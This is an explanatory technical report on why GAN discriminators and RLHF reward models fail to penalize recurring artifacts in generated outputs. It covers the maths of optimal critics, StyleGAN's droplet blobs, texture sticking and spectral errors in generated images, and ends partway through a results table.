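# Why adversarial critics fail to penalize systematic artifacts in the outputs they judge

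## What a critic computes, and when it should punish an artifact

In this report, a critic is any learned model whose judgments are used to train or check another model. For example, an image generator can train against a network that is trained to distinguish its pictures from photographs, and a chat model can train against a network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The model being trained is called the policy, or the generator when it makes images.

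A systematic artifact is a feature that recurs across a policy's outputs far more often than in the real or desired data and adds no quality. Conspicuous artifacts can survive training against a critic, even though the critic receives thousands of examples of them and a steady penalty should train them away. For example, NVIDIA's image generator StyleGAN put blobs resembling water droplets into most of its pictures. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) called this puzzling, because the critic should have been able to detect the blobs.

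Whether a critic should punish an artifact depends on what its score measures. Discriminators and reward models, the two main kinds of critic, measure different things.

### Discriminators

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator and a discriminator train together. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample. The discriminator D takes a sample x, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1: its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks push one quantity in opposite directions:

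$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol E stands for an average. D raises the sum by giving real samples scores near 1 and generated samples scores near 0. G lowers it by producing samples that D scores near 1.

Now freeze the generator and let D become as good as it can be. For any single x, the sum comes down to $p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$, where the two p's are the densities of x among real and generated samples. An expression of the form $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ peaks at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the optimal discriminator is

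$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{policy}}(x)}$$

The score compares two frequencies. D has direct access to neither (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026), so it has to learn the comparison from samples.

Suppose that 1% of real photographs and 20% of generated ones contain a lens flare, and that the two sets match in every other respect. An ideal discriminator then gives a picture with a flare a score of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or 0.048, and a picture without one a score of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80), or 0.553. The picture with a flare scores lower only because the generator produces flares too often. The same would happen with smiles or blue skies, because an ideal discriminator gives a low score to any feature that is too frequent, whether or not it looks bad.

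The penalty shrinks as the generator's flare rate falls toward the real rate of 1%. When 5% of generated pictures have a flare, the scores are 0.167 with a flare and 0.510 without. At 1%, both are 0.5. If the generator overshoots and puts flares in only 0.2% of its pictures, a picture with a flare scores 0.83, and training makes flares more common again. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in general, the game has a single optimum, where the generator's distribution equals that of the data and D outputs one half everywhere. If no real photograph contains a certain blob, $p_{\text{real}}$ is zero, so the ideal score for a picture with that blob is zero however often the generator produces it.

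All this describes an ideal discriminator. The proof that the generator converges needs conditions that no real training run meets: both networks must have enough capacity, D must reach its optimum at every step, and the generator's distribution must be updated directly rather than through a network's weights. Training D to its optimum each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so Goodfellow and colleagues proposed alternating between a few updates of D and one of G. In their experiments, they used one update of each. With this method, D stays near its optimum only if G changes slowly.

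Limited capacity matters more than the low score for a flare suggests. A discriminator that could use only the flare, shown equal numbers of real and generated pictures, would label 59.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Training improves the discriminator's average performance, so this modest cue competes for capacity with any others that bring a larger gain.

A confident discriminator can also leave the generator with hardly any gradient. Early in training, D rejects generated samples with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is almost flat in that region. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximize log D instead, which keeps the same end point and gives a stronger gradient at the start.

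### Reward models

The usual critic of a chat model is a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the answer that someone preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version, which follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model r gives every answer a number, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability of a preference:

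$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal rewards mean even odds; a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. Training minimizes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Only differences enter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that comparisons therefore fix a reward only up to a shift that may vary from prompt to prompt, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one in the preference data.

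After this the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy π generates answers, and training adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second part is the KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π minus log $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets its price. Lambert describes a penalty of this kind as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes the objective exactly:

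$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(reward / β), and rescale so that the total is 1.

That exponential can turn a small difference in reward into a very large difference in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers that are initially equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, the higher-reward answer ends up more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

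The formula also predicts how often the trained model will use a particular phrase. Suppose the phrase occurs in 1% of the starting model's answers and receives a bonus of 0.1, all else being equal. With β at 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' training runs, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of exp(5), about 148, and it ends up in 60% of answers. With β at 0.1, it would end up in 2.7%. With no bonus, it stays at 1% whatever β is.

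The reward r(x, y) does not depend on how often a feature occurs across answers, so the phrase earns the same 0.1 when it is in 60% of answers as when it was in 1%. A discriminator also scores one sample at a time, but training keeps updating it on the generator's latest output, so its score depends on $p_{\text{policy}}$. A fixed reward model gets no such updates. Its human labels don't capture frequency either, because each label compares only two answers. For example, one goblin in one answer is harmless, and ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins becomes visible only over many conversations.

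A construction in Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, makes the difference exact. It builds a discriminator out of a reward model R and the policy's own probability q for an output:

$$D = \frac{\exp(R)/Z}{\exp(R)/Z + q}$$

The log-odds that the output is real then equal R − log Z − log q. The log q term penalizes an output more the more frequent it is, and without that term this discriminator would be a reward model.

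The KL penalty in RLHF does depend on the policy's own probabilities. Korbak and colleagues fold it into the reward, which becomes r + β(log $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ − log π). But it compares the policy with the starting model, not with human writing. If the starting model uses a phrase in 20% of answers, where people would use it in 1%, and the reward model is indifferent to the phrase, the penalty keeps the policy near 20%. To bring the share down to 1% with β at 0.02, the reward model would have to score answers containing the phrase about 0.064 lower.

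In practice, indifference may have a worse effect than that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines training on expected reward, which weights each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger update and becomes even more likely relative to the other. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency, which adds the missing term explicitly. In a small two-dimensional test world with several equally good regions, GRPO, a standard training algorithm, put most of its probability on a single region. With the division, it covered all of them, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The gain was much smaller in a four-dimensional version.

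Sinha and colleagues treat a KL penalty as merely opposing this drift. GX-Chen and colleagues show that there is no drift at the exact optimum of the penalized objective, where answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model. The two results are compatible because a real run can stop well short of the optimum, so a habit may spread somewhat even where the reward model never scored it higher.

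### Four questions for every case

When an artifact survives, the explanation has to lie somewhere in this machinery. Four questions help to find it:

1. Can the critic register the artifact?
2. Does the critic's score fall when the artifact is present?
3. Can the policy drop the artifact without losing something else?
4. Does the critic keep up as the policy changes?

A critic can detect an artifact only if its inputs contain evidence of the artifact and it has the capacity to recognize that evidence. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) tested discriminators without a generator by letting them correct the pixels of an image directly. The discriminators could detect fine detail but struggled when it was faint. A held-out classifier, trained separately from the policy, can help test for such a limit. If it detects the artifact easily, the outputs contain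 the evidence, and if it also shares the critic's architecture, lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for the critic's failure.

A critic can detect an artifact without lowering the output's score. If the score stays the same, the critic has a blind spot, meaning that its score does not respond to a difference between good and bad outputs. If the score rises, the critic rewards the artifact. These cases are easy to confuse from outside because the artifact survives in both, but they need different fixes. A larger critic, or one with more detailed input, may remove a blind spot. But if the people who labelled a reward model's training pairs liked the artifact, a larger model will only learn that preference more accurately.

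The optimum for a fixed reward model gives a rough test of whether the model rewards an artifact. If the artifact is about as common in the trained policy's outputs as in the starting model's, that suggests the reward model is indifferent to it. A rise from 1% to 60% of outputs suggests that the reward model favors the artifact, although the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe could account for part of the rise. A discriminator at its optimum cannot reward an artifact that is more common in generated outputs than in real data, so any discriminator that does is some way from its optimum.

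The critic may lower the score, but not by enough. In the example with the phrase at 20%, a mark-down of 0.01 would bring the phrase down only to 13%.

Sometimes an artifact persists because the policy, here an image generator, has trouble correcting it. Schwarz and colleagues also tested generators without a discriminator, training them to reproduce ten given images. Generators that enlarge an image by inserting zeros between its pixels tended to leave a checkerboard pattern, which the ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss barely penalized. When the researchers added a loss that was sensitive to faint detail, the same generators learned to remove the pattern. Generators that enlarge by smooth interpolation instead produce too little fine detail, and the extra loss helped them much less. A critic that penalized this fault would therefore do little to correct it.

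A fixed reward model also never keeps up with the changing policy. Lambert describes the typical result, in which the training reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Tests of the reward model can miss this because they use answers collected beforehand, and the policy now produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on the earlier answers can show whether a repair removed a bias or shifted it onto another feature, even with access to the true reward.

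Training regularly updates the discriminator, but only against the current generator, and the generator learns only what the current discriminator penalizes. Under this co-adaptation, a discriminator can be fully up to date with its generator and still pass an artifact that a newly trained discriminator would catch.

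## Water-droplet blobs in StyleGAN faces

In 2019, StyleGAN produced the most realistic artificial faces of any image generator. Its images contained small, droplet-like blobs, usually away from the face.

The generator builds a picture in stages, starting with a 4×4 grid of pixels and repeatedly doubling the resolution until it reaches 1024×1024. Each stage has feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned feature is present at each location. Karras and colleagues found the blob in these maps as well as in the finished pictures. It starts to form at around 64×64, is present in every feature map from there on, and gets stronger as the resolution rises. Even pictures that look clean usually have it in their feature maps.

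### How a spike gets past normalization

Karras and colleagues traced the blob to an operation inside the generator called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN. StyleGAN controls the look of a picture through a "style", a set of numbers that it feeds into every layer. AdaIN applies the style in two steps. It first normalizes each feature map by subtracting the map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Then it multiplies the result by one number from the style and adds another. Song, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Proliferation*, write the operation as

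$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th feature map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all locations, and $y_{s,i}$ and $y_{b,i}$ are the two numbers from the style. After the first step, every map has the same overall strength. If one map was ten times as strong as another, later layers can no longer tell.

Karras and colleagues hypothesize that the blob lets the generator get around instance normalization. A strong spike in one small spot dominates the feature map's standard deviation, so the generator can use it to control the signal strength in the rest of the map.

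For example, normalization leaves a 64×64 map with mean 0 and variance 1 unchanged. If one of its 4,096 pixels is set to 640, the variance rises by about 640²/4,096, or 100, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10. Dividing by it shrinks all the other pixels about tenfold and brings the spike down to about 64. With a spike of 320, the other pixels would shrink only about fivefold, and the spike would come out at about 63. The spike's original height thus determines the scale of the rest of the map but barely affects the spike's own height after normalization.

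The style also sets each map's strength through $y_{s,i}$, but $y_{s,i}$ is a simple linear function of the style vector and doesn't depend on what the map contains. A spike can depend on the map's contents, which presumably makes it the more flexible control.

The forum user stpidhorskyi, in *Removing blob artifact from StyleGAN generations without retraining. Inspired by StyleGAN2*, had an earlier guess about the spike's purpose: the generator works better if some maps are mostly negative, but normalization always resets their mean to zero. A blob can get around this by raising the mean before normalization, which a single pixel barely moves. If 40 of the 4,096 pixels had the value 640, the mean would rise to about 6, and nearly all the remaining pixels would be negative after normalization. *Progressive Growing of Video Tokenizers for Temporally Compact Latent Spaces* (2025) gives this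 guess some support. It describes a video-compression network that left similar spots in its output until its developers stopped subtracting the mean in a related kind of normalization. The redesigned StyleGAN doesn't subtract the mean either, so its success doesn't show which of the two guesses is right, but both imply that the blob does something useful for the generator.

### Evidence that the generator depends on the blob

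When Karras and colleagues trained the generator without the normalization step, the blobs disappeared. This links the blobs to normalization, but it doesn't show that they were useful.

Better evidence comes from the rare pictures, perhaps 0.1% of them, in which no droplet forms and the image is severely corrupted. Karras and colleagues compared one of these with a normal picture at successive stages of the generator. At 64×64 the two looked much the same. At 128×128 the corrupted picture had no droplet, and its facial features were stronger than they should have been, as the arithmetic above predicts. At 256×256 the signal overshot, and several stray droplets formed in the later stages. They think the generator "fully relies" on the droplet. They show only one such picture, and some earlier fault might have both prevented the droplet and ruined the face, but the order of events fits their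 hypothesis well.

This particular design depends on the blobs, but generating faces doesn't in general require them. The generator without normalization even had a slightly better Fréchet inception distance (FID), the standard quality score for image generators. FID compares the features that a separate image classifier extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. But without normalization, the effects of the styles accumulated from layer to layer, and users could no longer control coarse and fine features separately.

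The final fix, demodulation, keeps that control. It replaces the measured strength of a map with an expected one. A style multiplies each incoming map i by a scale $s_i$, which is equivalent to multiplying the weights of the next convolution: $w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}$, where j is the outgoing map and k the position within the convolution's small window. If the incoming values are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the outgoing map has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Demodulation divides the weights by that amount:

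$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The divisor depends only on the weights, so a spike in the feature map no longer shrinks the other values, and producing one no longer helps the generator. Demodulation removed the blobs from both the images and the feature maps.

FID was practically the same for a face generator that put blobs into most of its images (4.40) as for one that didn't (4.39). For cars, it improved from 3.27 to 3.04. FID may have registered the improvement in faces while a loss elsewhere cancelled it out. But precision, the share of generated images that resemble the training data, should also rise when a common defect goes away, and for faces it fell from 0.721 to 0.702. Both metrics rely on classifiers that respond more to texture than to shape. These results don't show how the discriminator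 scored the blobs, since it is a different network with different training, but they do show that a capable image network can be nearly insensitive to a flaw that people notice at once.

Demodulation relies on the incoming maps having a standard deviation of 1, but Song and colleagues found that they often don't. In the later versions StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, a map with abnormally large values can then dominate more and more maps in later layers, causing visible defects in the picture. The researchers removed the defects by setting one such map to zero in an early layer, and produced similar defects by inserting that map into a good picture.

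Spikes that work together with normalization also occur in networks that train without any critic. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied language models, in which a few internal values are often thousands of times larger than the rest. They trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models, and in the standard one the largest value was about 6,000. Replacing the normalization layers with a function that treats each number separately reduced it to 73, but the model would only train at a much lower learning rate, and its final loss was worse (2.216 instead of 1.964). When they kept normalization but capped the values at 100, training failed. Adding gates that let the model rescale its signals directly instead reduced the largest value to 430 and improved the loss slightly, to 1.951. Although these models perform a very different task, the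 pattern is what Karras and colleagues' hypothesis would predict, in that the large values serve a function and the model relies on them less when it has another way to perform it.

Something similar may happen in video generation. *Movie Gen* (2024) reports spots in decoded video that came from unusually large values in the compressed code. Its developers suspect the network was storing important global information in those values, and they added a heavily weighted penalty on these outliers.

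### A rival account: noise that normalization amplifies

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, explain the blobs without giving them any function. StyleGAN adds random noise at every layer to vary details such as stray hairs. Training concentrates on the face and controls the background less tightly, so in some feature map the noise will happen to produce a few very high values in the background. Later layers pass these on, and instance normalization amplifies them. If a bright region covers a fraction α of a map, and everything else is close to zero, normalization brings the region to a height of about

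$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

Small regions gain the most. A facial feature that covers 10% of the map comes out at 3, while a single pixel in 4,096 comes out at 64.

In support of this account, Tan and colleagues ran the generator several times on the same face with different noise. The face hardly changed, but the blob moved. They also retrained StyleGAN repeatedly, each time undoing one of its changes from its predecessor, Progressive GAN, which didn't produce blobs. The blobs disappeared only when they restored pixel normalization. Pixel normalization divides the values at each location by their typical size across all maps at that location, so a spike doesn't affect the rest of its own map.

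Removing the noise did not eliminate the blobs. This fits the account poorly, because it means that noise can determine where a blob appears but isn't needed to produce one. Another experiment is also easier to explain if the generator depends on the blob. When Tan and colleagues switched off the 8×8 unit that was most active where the blob would form, the blob moved somewhere else. When they switched off the most active unit at the new location, it moved again. They take this to mean that several channels produce the blob together and that the strongest determines its position. But a generator that needed a spike and could get it from several places would behave the same way.

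The amplification formula can't show whether the blob is just amplified noise or something the generator uses, as Karras and colleagues hypothesize, because both accounts rely on the same arithmetic. Both also predict that removing instance normalization will remove the blobs. But if the blob is just amplified noise, a picture without one should look fine or better than usual. The pictures without droplets are corrupted instead, which favors the view that the generator uses the blob, although more than one worked example would help.

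Pixel normalization alone removed the blobs but made the faces worse. Tan and colleagues' remedy, pixel-instance normalization, computes both pixel and instance normalization and mixes them, using a weight between 0 and 1 learned separately for each channel. After training, early layers used mostly instance normalization and later layers mostly pixel normalization. The resulting faces had no blobs and looked better than those from pixel normalization alone, though the evidence is sample images rather than a quality score.

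### What the discriminator may have done

If the generator depends on the blob, the discriminator could penalize it and still fail to remove it. In the example above, if a training step lowers the spike from 640 to 576, the standard deviation falls from about 10 to about 9, and every other pixel in the map becomes 11% stronger. The later layers have adapted to the weaker signal, so the face gets worse, and the discriminator penalizes that too. Training follows the total score in small steps, so it can keep the blob when every small step away from it lowers the total score, even though the picture would score higher without the blob.

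This explanation only works if the discriminator penalized the blob modestly. If no real photograph contains such a blob, an ideal discriminator would have given nearly every StyleGAN picture a score of zero because of the blob alone, and it is hard to see what could outweigh that. So the real discriminator probably responded much more weakly. It may have barely detected the blob, or enough real photographs may have blurry spots in the background that a blob was only weak evidence that a picture was fake.

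Karras and colleagues didn't test which of these was true, since they report no discriminator scores for pictures with and without blobs. The forum post by stpidhorskyi shows how to remove the blobs from a trained StyleGAN's pictures without retraining, which could supply matched pairs for that comparison.

The nearest published test concerns Progressive GAN and other kinds of defect, such as distorted churches and partly transparent objects. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled generated pictures by hand as normal or defective. They labelled 39% of the celebrity faces defective. The discriminator's scores for the two groups overlapped, and pictures with worse defects didn't get correspondingly lower scores. Two pictures with similar background faults got clearly different scores. Yet a simple classifier, built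 on a standard image network and trained on 2,000 labelled pictures, learned to highlight the defective regions. The pictures therefore contained evidence of the defects that the discriminator's score didn't reliably reflect. However, the classifier learned from human labels, which a discriminator never gets, and a result about varied defects in some pictures may not carry over to one blob that recurs in most of them.

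### Faults that appear only in motion

StyleGAN had another fault, which is easiest to see in video. When the generator's input changes gradually so that a head turns, the teeth stay aligned with the camera instead of turning with the head. Eyes and other features can also stay in place for a while and then jump to a new position. Karras and colleagues called these "phase" artifacts and attributed them to progressive growing, a training method that begins with small pictures and adds resolution in steps. Each resolution is the final output for a while, so the generator has to fill it with as much fine detail as it can hold. They believe that this leaves too much fine detail in the middle layers and makes it hard to place features precisely. StyleGAN2 therefore dropped progressive growing.

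In StyleGAN2 images, fine detail still stayed at the same pixels when the subject moved, an artifact that Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) called texture sticking. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, they averaged many StyleGAN2 images of animals made from nearly identical inputs. If all the details had moved together, the average should have been evenly blurred, but the fur stayed sharp.

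The cause was again in the generator. When a layer enlarges a 4×4 grid to 8×8 by copying each pixel, the old grid stays visible, and later layers can distinguish even pixels from odd ones. Because this happens at every resolution, those layers have enough information to compute absolute positions on the screen. Smoother enlargement leaves fainter traces, but the network can learn to amplify them. StyleGAN3 suppresses the traces with much stronger filters and removes other clues to position, such as the noise inputs and the image borders.

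The researchers left the discriminator unchanged. To measure the effect, they shifted the generator's input and checked whether the output shifted by the same amount. The score on faces rose from 13.6 decibels with a slightly modified StyleGAN2 to 61.2, which means the typical error fell from about a fifth of the full brightness range to less than a thousandth. FID went from 2.70 to 2.79, so by that measure the pictures were no better.

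A discriminator that judges single images cannot detect texture sticking in fur, because each picture can be a plausible photograph of a cat and the fault lies in how one picture changes into the next. Even if the generator matched the distribution of real photographs exactly, so that an ideal discriminator gave every picture a score of one half, the fur could still stick. StyleGAN2's discriminator computes one statistic over a batch of pictures, but the batch is a set of unrelated faces with no motion. A larger discriminator would have the same problem. To detect sticking, a discriminator would need to receive short videos or several pictures made from neighboring inputs.

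Teeth that face the camera when the head is turned are wrong even in a still picture. They also continued to move incorrectly in StyleGAN3, after the filters had fixed the hair and fur. In the 2021 paper, Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gives higher scores to faces with front teeth at certain pixel positions. This would make sense if the teeth are usually in about the same place in the training photographs, where the faces have a standard alignment. They didn't test the idea, but if it is right, the discriminator was raising the scores of images with this fault, and further changes to the generator alone would be unlikely to remove it. They suggest making the discriminator insensitive to position as well.

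## Wrong fine detail in generated images

Even in still images, GANs get the statistics of fine detail wrong, though people rarely notice. In *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, Jung and Keuper (2020) summarized each image as a curve showing how much coarse and fine detail it contains. Using these curves, logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, distinguished StyleGAN2's faces from photographs with 98% accuracy. StyleGAN2's discriminator is a much larger network trained on the same two kinds of image, yet training against it did not remove the discrepancy.

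### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

A sum of waves can reproduce any digital picture exactly. Each wave is a set of light and dark stripes with its own spacing, direction and strength. Its spatial frequency is the number of stripes in a given distance. The gradual shading of a cheek consists of low frequencies, and individual hairs need high ones. At the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold, each stripe is one pixel wide.

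The Fourier transform gives the amplitude, or strength, of each wave. The power spectrum shows the squared amplitudes by frequency, and researchers usually average it over all directions to get a single curve. In photographs, power is roughly proportional to 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. The finest detail has the highest frequencies and therefore the least power.

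The power spectrum of a generated image can fall too fast with increasing frequency, which makes the image look soft. It can also turn upward at the highest frequencies, which corresponds to a faint grid or checkerboard. StyleGAN2's spectrum has such an upturn.

### How enlargement produces a checkerboard

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards to the way generators enlarge their grids. One common method inserts zeros between existing values and then applies a learned filter to fill the gaps. A flat row 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. A filter with three weights, a, b and c, gives 5b when centered on an original value, because both neighbors are zero, and 5(a + c) when centered on an inserted zero. The flat row comes out striped unless b equals a + c. If all three weights are 1, the output alternates between 5 and 10. Applying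 the same filter along both dimensions of an image multiplies the unevenness, so some pixel values are four times as large as others.

The effect also appears in the power spectrum. The row 5, 0, 5, 0 is a constant 2.5 plus a wave of amplitude 2.5 that alternates at every pixel, so inserting the zeros has copied the lowest frequency to the highest. In general, inserting zeros copies the small grid's whole spectrum into the upper half of the new grid's spectrum, and the filter has to remove the copy.

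Odena and colleagues found checkerboards even in pictures from untrained generators with random weights. The checkerboards disappeared when they enlarged the grid by repeating each pixel and then applied the filter. The same change worked in networks for artistic style transfer, which aren't GANs.

This explains where the pattern comes from, but not why it survives training, which corrects most of an untrained generator's errors. The filter could learn to satisfy b = a + c, but Odena and colleagues think this is hard because it restricts many interacting filters at once.

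### Generator or discriminator?

Much of the later research also traced the errors to the generator. According to *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), earlier work had largely eliminated one discrepancy, in how fast power falls at high frequencies, by replacing zero insertion in the generator's last enlargement. But StyleGAN2, which enlarges by smooth interpolation, still has an upturn in power at high frequencies. The 2026 paper finds a similar upturn in various generators that don't end with zero insertion, and attributes it to the nonlinear functions between layers, which create harmonics at multiples of the frequencies already present.

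Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, attributed errors in fine detail to the discriminator. A discriminator shrinks an image in stages to a single score. Blurring the image before shrinking it removes the finest detail, while shrinking it without blurring turns that detail into false coarse patterns, like the ripples on a striped shirt on television. Chen and colleagues strengthened or weakened various bands of high frequencies in 1,000 real images, and the average score from StyleGAN's discriminator hardly changed unless the band was wide. They also trained a small GAN on a single 16×16 checkerboard, which it failed to reproduce. The same generator design succeeded when they added a classifier of the power spectrum to the discriminator.

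These experiments show a weak response to fine detail, but they don't show that shrinking is the cause. Even the discriminator in the checkerboard experiment applies filters before it first shrinks the picture. A filter that responds to alternating pixels can turn a checkerboard into a uniformly strong signal that survives shrinking. Chen and colleagues also tried a discriminator that keeps all the information when it shrinks a picture. This should have helped if lost information were the whole problem, but FID on bedroom pictures worsened from 25.87 to 148.05. They suspect that the discriminator had trouble learning the content of the pictures among so much detail and noise.

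Jung and Keuper have better evidence that the discriminator is at fault. They gave the generator of a small GAN a larger filter in its last upsampling step and three extra layers, which should have made the spectrum easier to correct. FID improved from 18.4 to 15.5, but a classifier that used only the spectrum recognized the generated images 98% of the time, up from 86%. The generator used its extra capacity for other improvements, presumably because the discriminator penalized errors in the spectrum only weakly.

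### Testing each network alone

Schwarz and colleagues tested the generator and discriminator separately, because either could be at fault in full GAN training. Fine detail in photographs is always faint, so a network that gets it wrong may have trouble with high frequencies or with low amplitudes. To tell these apart, they made 64×64 toy images whose power was concentrated in two equal peaks, at about 10% and 80% of the maximum frequency. A network that has trouble with high frequencies should miss the second peak, while one that has trouble with low amplitudes should match both peaks and go wrong between them, where there is little power.

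Schwarz and colleagues trained generators to reproduce ten images by minimizing the average squared difference between pixels. With bilinear interpolation, which enlarges images smoothly, the generator learned the low-frequency peak first and never matched the high-frequency one. Its typical error was about 9% of the full brightness range. With zero insertion, the generator learned both peaks equally fast and its typical error was about 1%, but a checkerboard pattern remained. Every enlargement method did badly at frequencies between the peaks.

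The squared-error loss explains why. By Parseval's theorem, the total squared error over the N pixels in a row equals, up to a constant, the total squared error over frequencies:

$$\sum_{n} \left|x_n^{\text{pred}} - x_n^{\text{target}}\right|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} \left|\mathcal{F}[x^{\text{pred}} - x^{\text{target}}]_k\right|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}[\cdot]_k$ is the Fourier transform at frequency k. Suppose the correct image contains one wave with an amplitude of 100 brightness levels and another with an amplitude of 1. The generator makes the strong wave 10% too weak and the faint one twice as strong as it should be, so the errors have amplitudes of 10 and 1. An error wave of amplitude A adds A²/2 to the average squared error, so the 10% error in the strong wave adds 50 and the 100% error in the faint one adds 0.5.

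A loss on the logarithm of the power reverses this. The strong wave has 0.81 times the right power and the faint one has 4 times. The squared logarithms are 0.044 and 1.92, so the faint wave now adds 43 times as much to the loss. Schwarz and colleagues' generators learned to remove the checkerboard when trained with an extra loss of this kind, so zero insertion doesn't make the pattern inevitable.

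In the second test, the researchers examined the discriminator by replacing the generator with ten grids of freely adjustable pixels, each with its own label. The discriminator received one real image per label, and training alternated between updating the discriminator and adjusting the pixels to raise the scores it gave them. A grid of free pixels is not biased toward any frequency, so persistent errors must come from the discriminator's training signal.

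Both frequency peaks in the toy images appeared at about the same pace with each of three common methods for shrinking images inside the discriminator. The discriminators could therefore detect high frequencies, contrary to Chen and colleagues' explanation, but the faint frequencies between the peaks stayed wrong.

Discriminators that shrink the picture in stages left visible artifacts in the reconstructed pictures. A fully connected discriminator, which doesn't shrink the picture this way, gave cleaner results. Odena and colleagues had already seen a similar effect with a generator that had no bias for or against checkerboards. A discriminator whose first filter moved two pixels at a time caused strong checkerboards, while one with an ordinary first layer left only very mild ones. With the larger steps, some pixels receive much more of the gradient than their neighbors, so the discriminator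 itself can create the artifact.

Insensitivity to faint detail also fits the experiment with StyleGAN's discriminator, since the high frequencies that Chen and colleagues altered were faint in real photographs. It doesn't fit their failed checkerboard experiment, because the checkerboard was a strong pattern. However, their generator used bilinear interpolation, so it may have needed a stronger training signal than the ordinary discriminator provided.

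It is less clear why discriminators miss faint patterns. The arithmetic above applies to a squared-error loss, which discriminators don't use, and an ideal discriminator would reject any pattern that occurs only in generated images, however faint. But the discriminators in these tests were trained with a penalty on how steeply their scores change around real images, a common way to stabilize GAN training. If the score can change only gradually as pixels change, a pattern of one or two brightness levels can't change it much. That may be part of the reason, but Schwarz and colleagues didn't test it by varying the penalty.

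### Adding a critic for the spectrum

If the ordinary discriminator barely responds to an image's spectrum, a second discriminator could judge only the spectrum. Jung and Keuper built one that takes the power spectrum, averaged over directions, and passes it through a single layer. It needs only 726 parameters for a 1024×1024 image.

Correcting the spectrum worked well in small GANs. In one that produced 64×64 faces, it cut the accuracy of a newly trained spectral classifier from 94% to about 55%, where 50% is chance, and FID stayed at 15.5. StyleGAN2 was harder to fix. Jung and Keuper reduced the gap between its average spectrum and that of photographs by about four fifths, but FID worsened from 2.73 to 3.33.

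Schwarz and colleagues also fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with a spectral discriminator on three image datasets. They evaluated the results with a separately trained detector that used only the shape of the top quarter of the spectrum.

| Pictures | Detector accuracy, original | Detector accuracy, with spectral discriminator | FID, original | FID, with spectral discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
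| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

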